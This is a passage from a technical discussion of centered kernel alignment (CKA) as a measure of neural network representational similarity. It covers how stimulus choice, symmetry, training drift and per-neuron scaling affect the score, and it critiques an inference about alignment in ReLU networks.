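The CKA between these two versions is 0.82 with four test stimuli 90 degrees apart and 0.94 with stimuli spread evenly around the whole circle, so much of the apparent difference comes from the choice of test stimuli. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that training can make such codes drift, including in networks that encode images. CKA between two checkpoints could then fall even though the network performs just as well.

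If the symmetry is known, a researcher can rotate the stimuli shown to one network and look for the angle that gives the highest CKA. In this example, rotating them by 45 degrees raises the score to 1. Searching over angles needs the same calibration as searching over layers. For natural images, the relevant symmetry may be unknown. The search also isn't justified if the task treats some orientations differently, as when upright and upside-down objects have different meanings.

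Two networks can have a low CKA even if their neurons match one to one apart from scale. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call such networks strongly aligned, and call networks weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map turns one network's activations into the other's. For ReLU networks, exact weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies a one-to-one match at the earlier layer for all neurons whose nonlinearity the task uses. Yamins and Nayebi infer that the choice of similarity measure matters little for hard tasks.

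That inference doesn't extend to raw CKA, because under the theorem each ReLU neuron can have its own scale. Suppose two networks have the same 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, except that one neuron's activations are ten times as large in the second network. The networks are strongly aligned, but their CKA is 0.20. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation raises the score to 1. In real networks, however, this also discards differences in scale that helped linear CKA match layers in the translation models.
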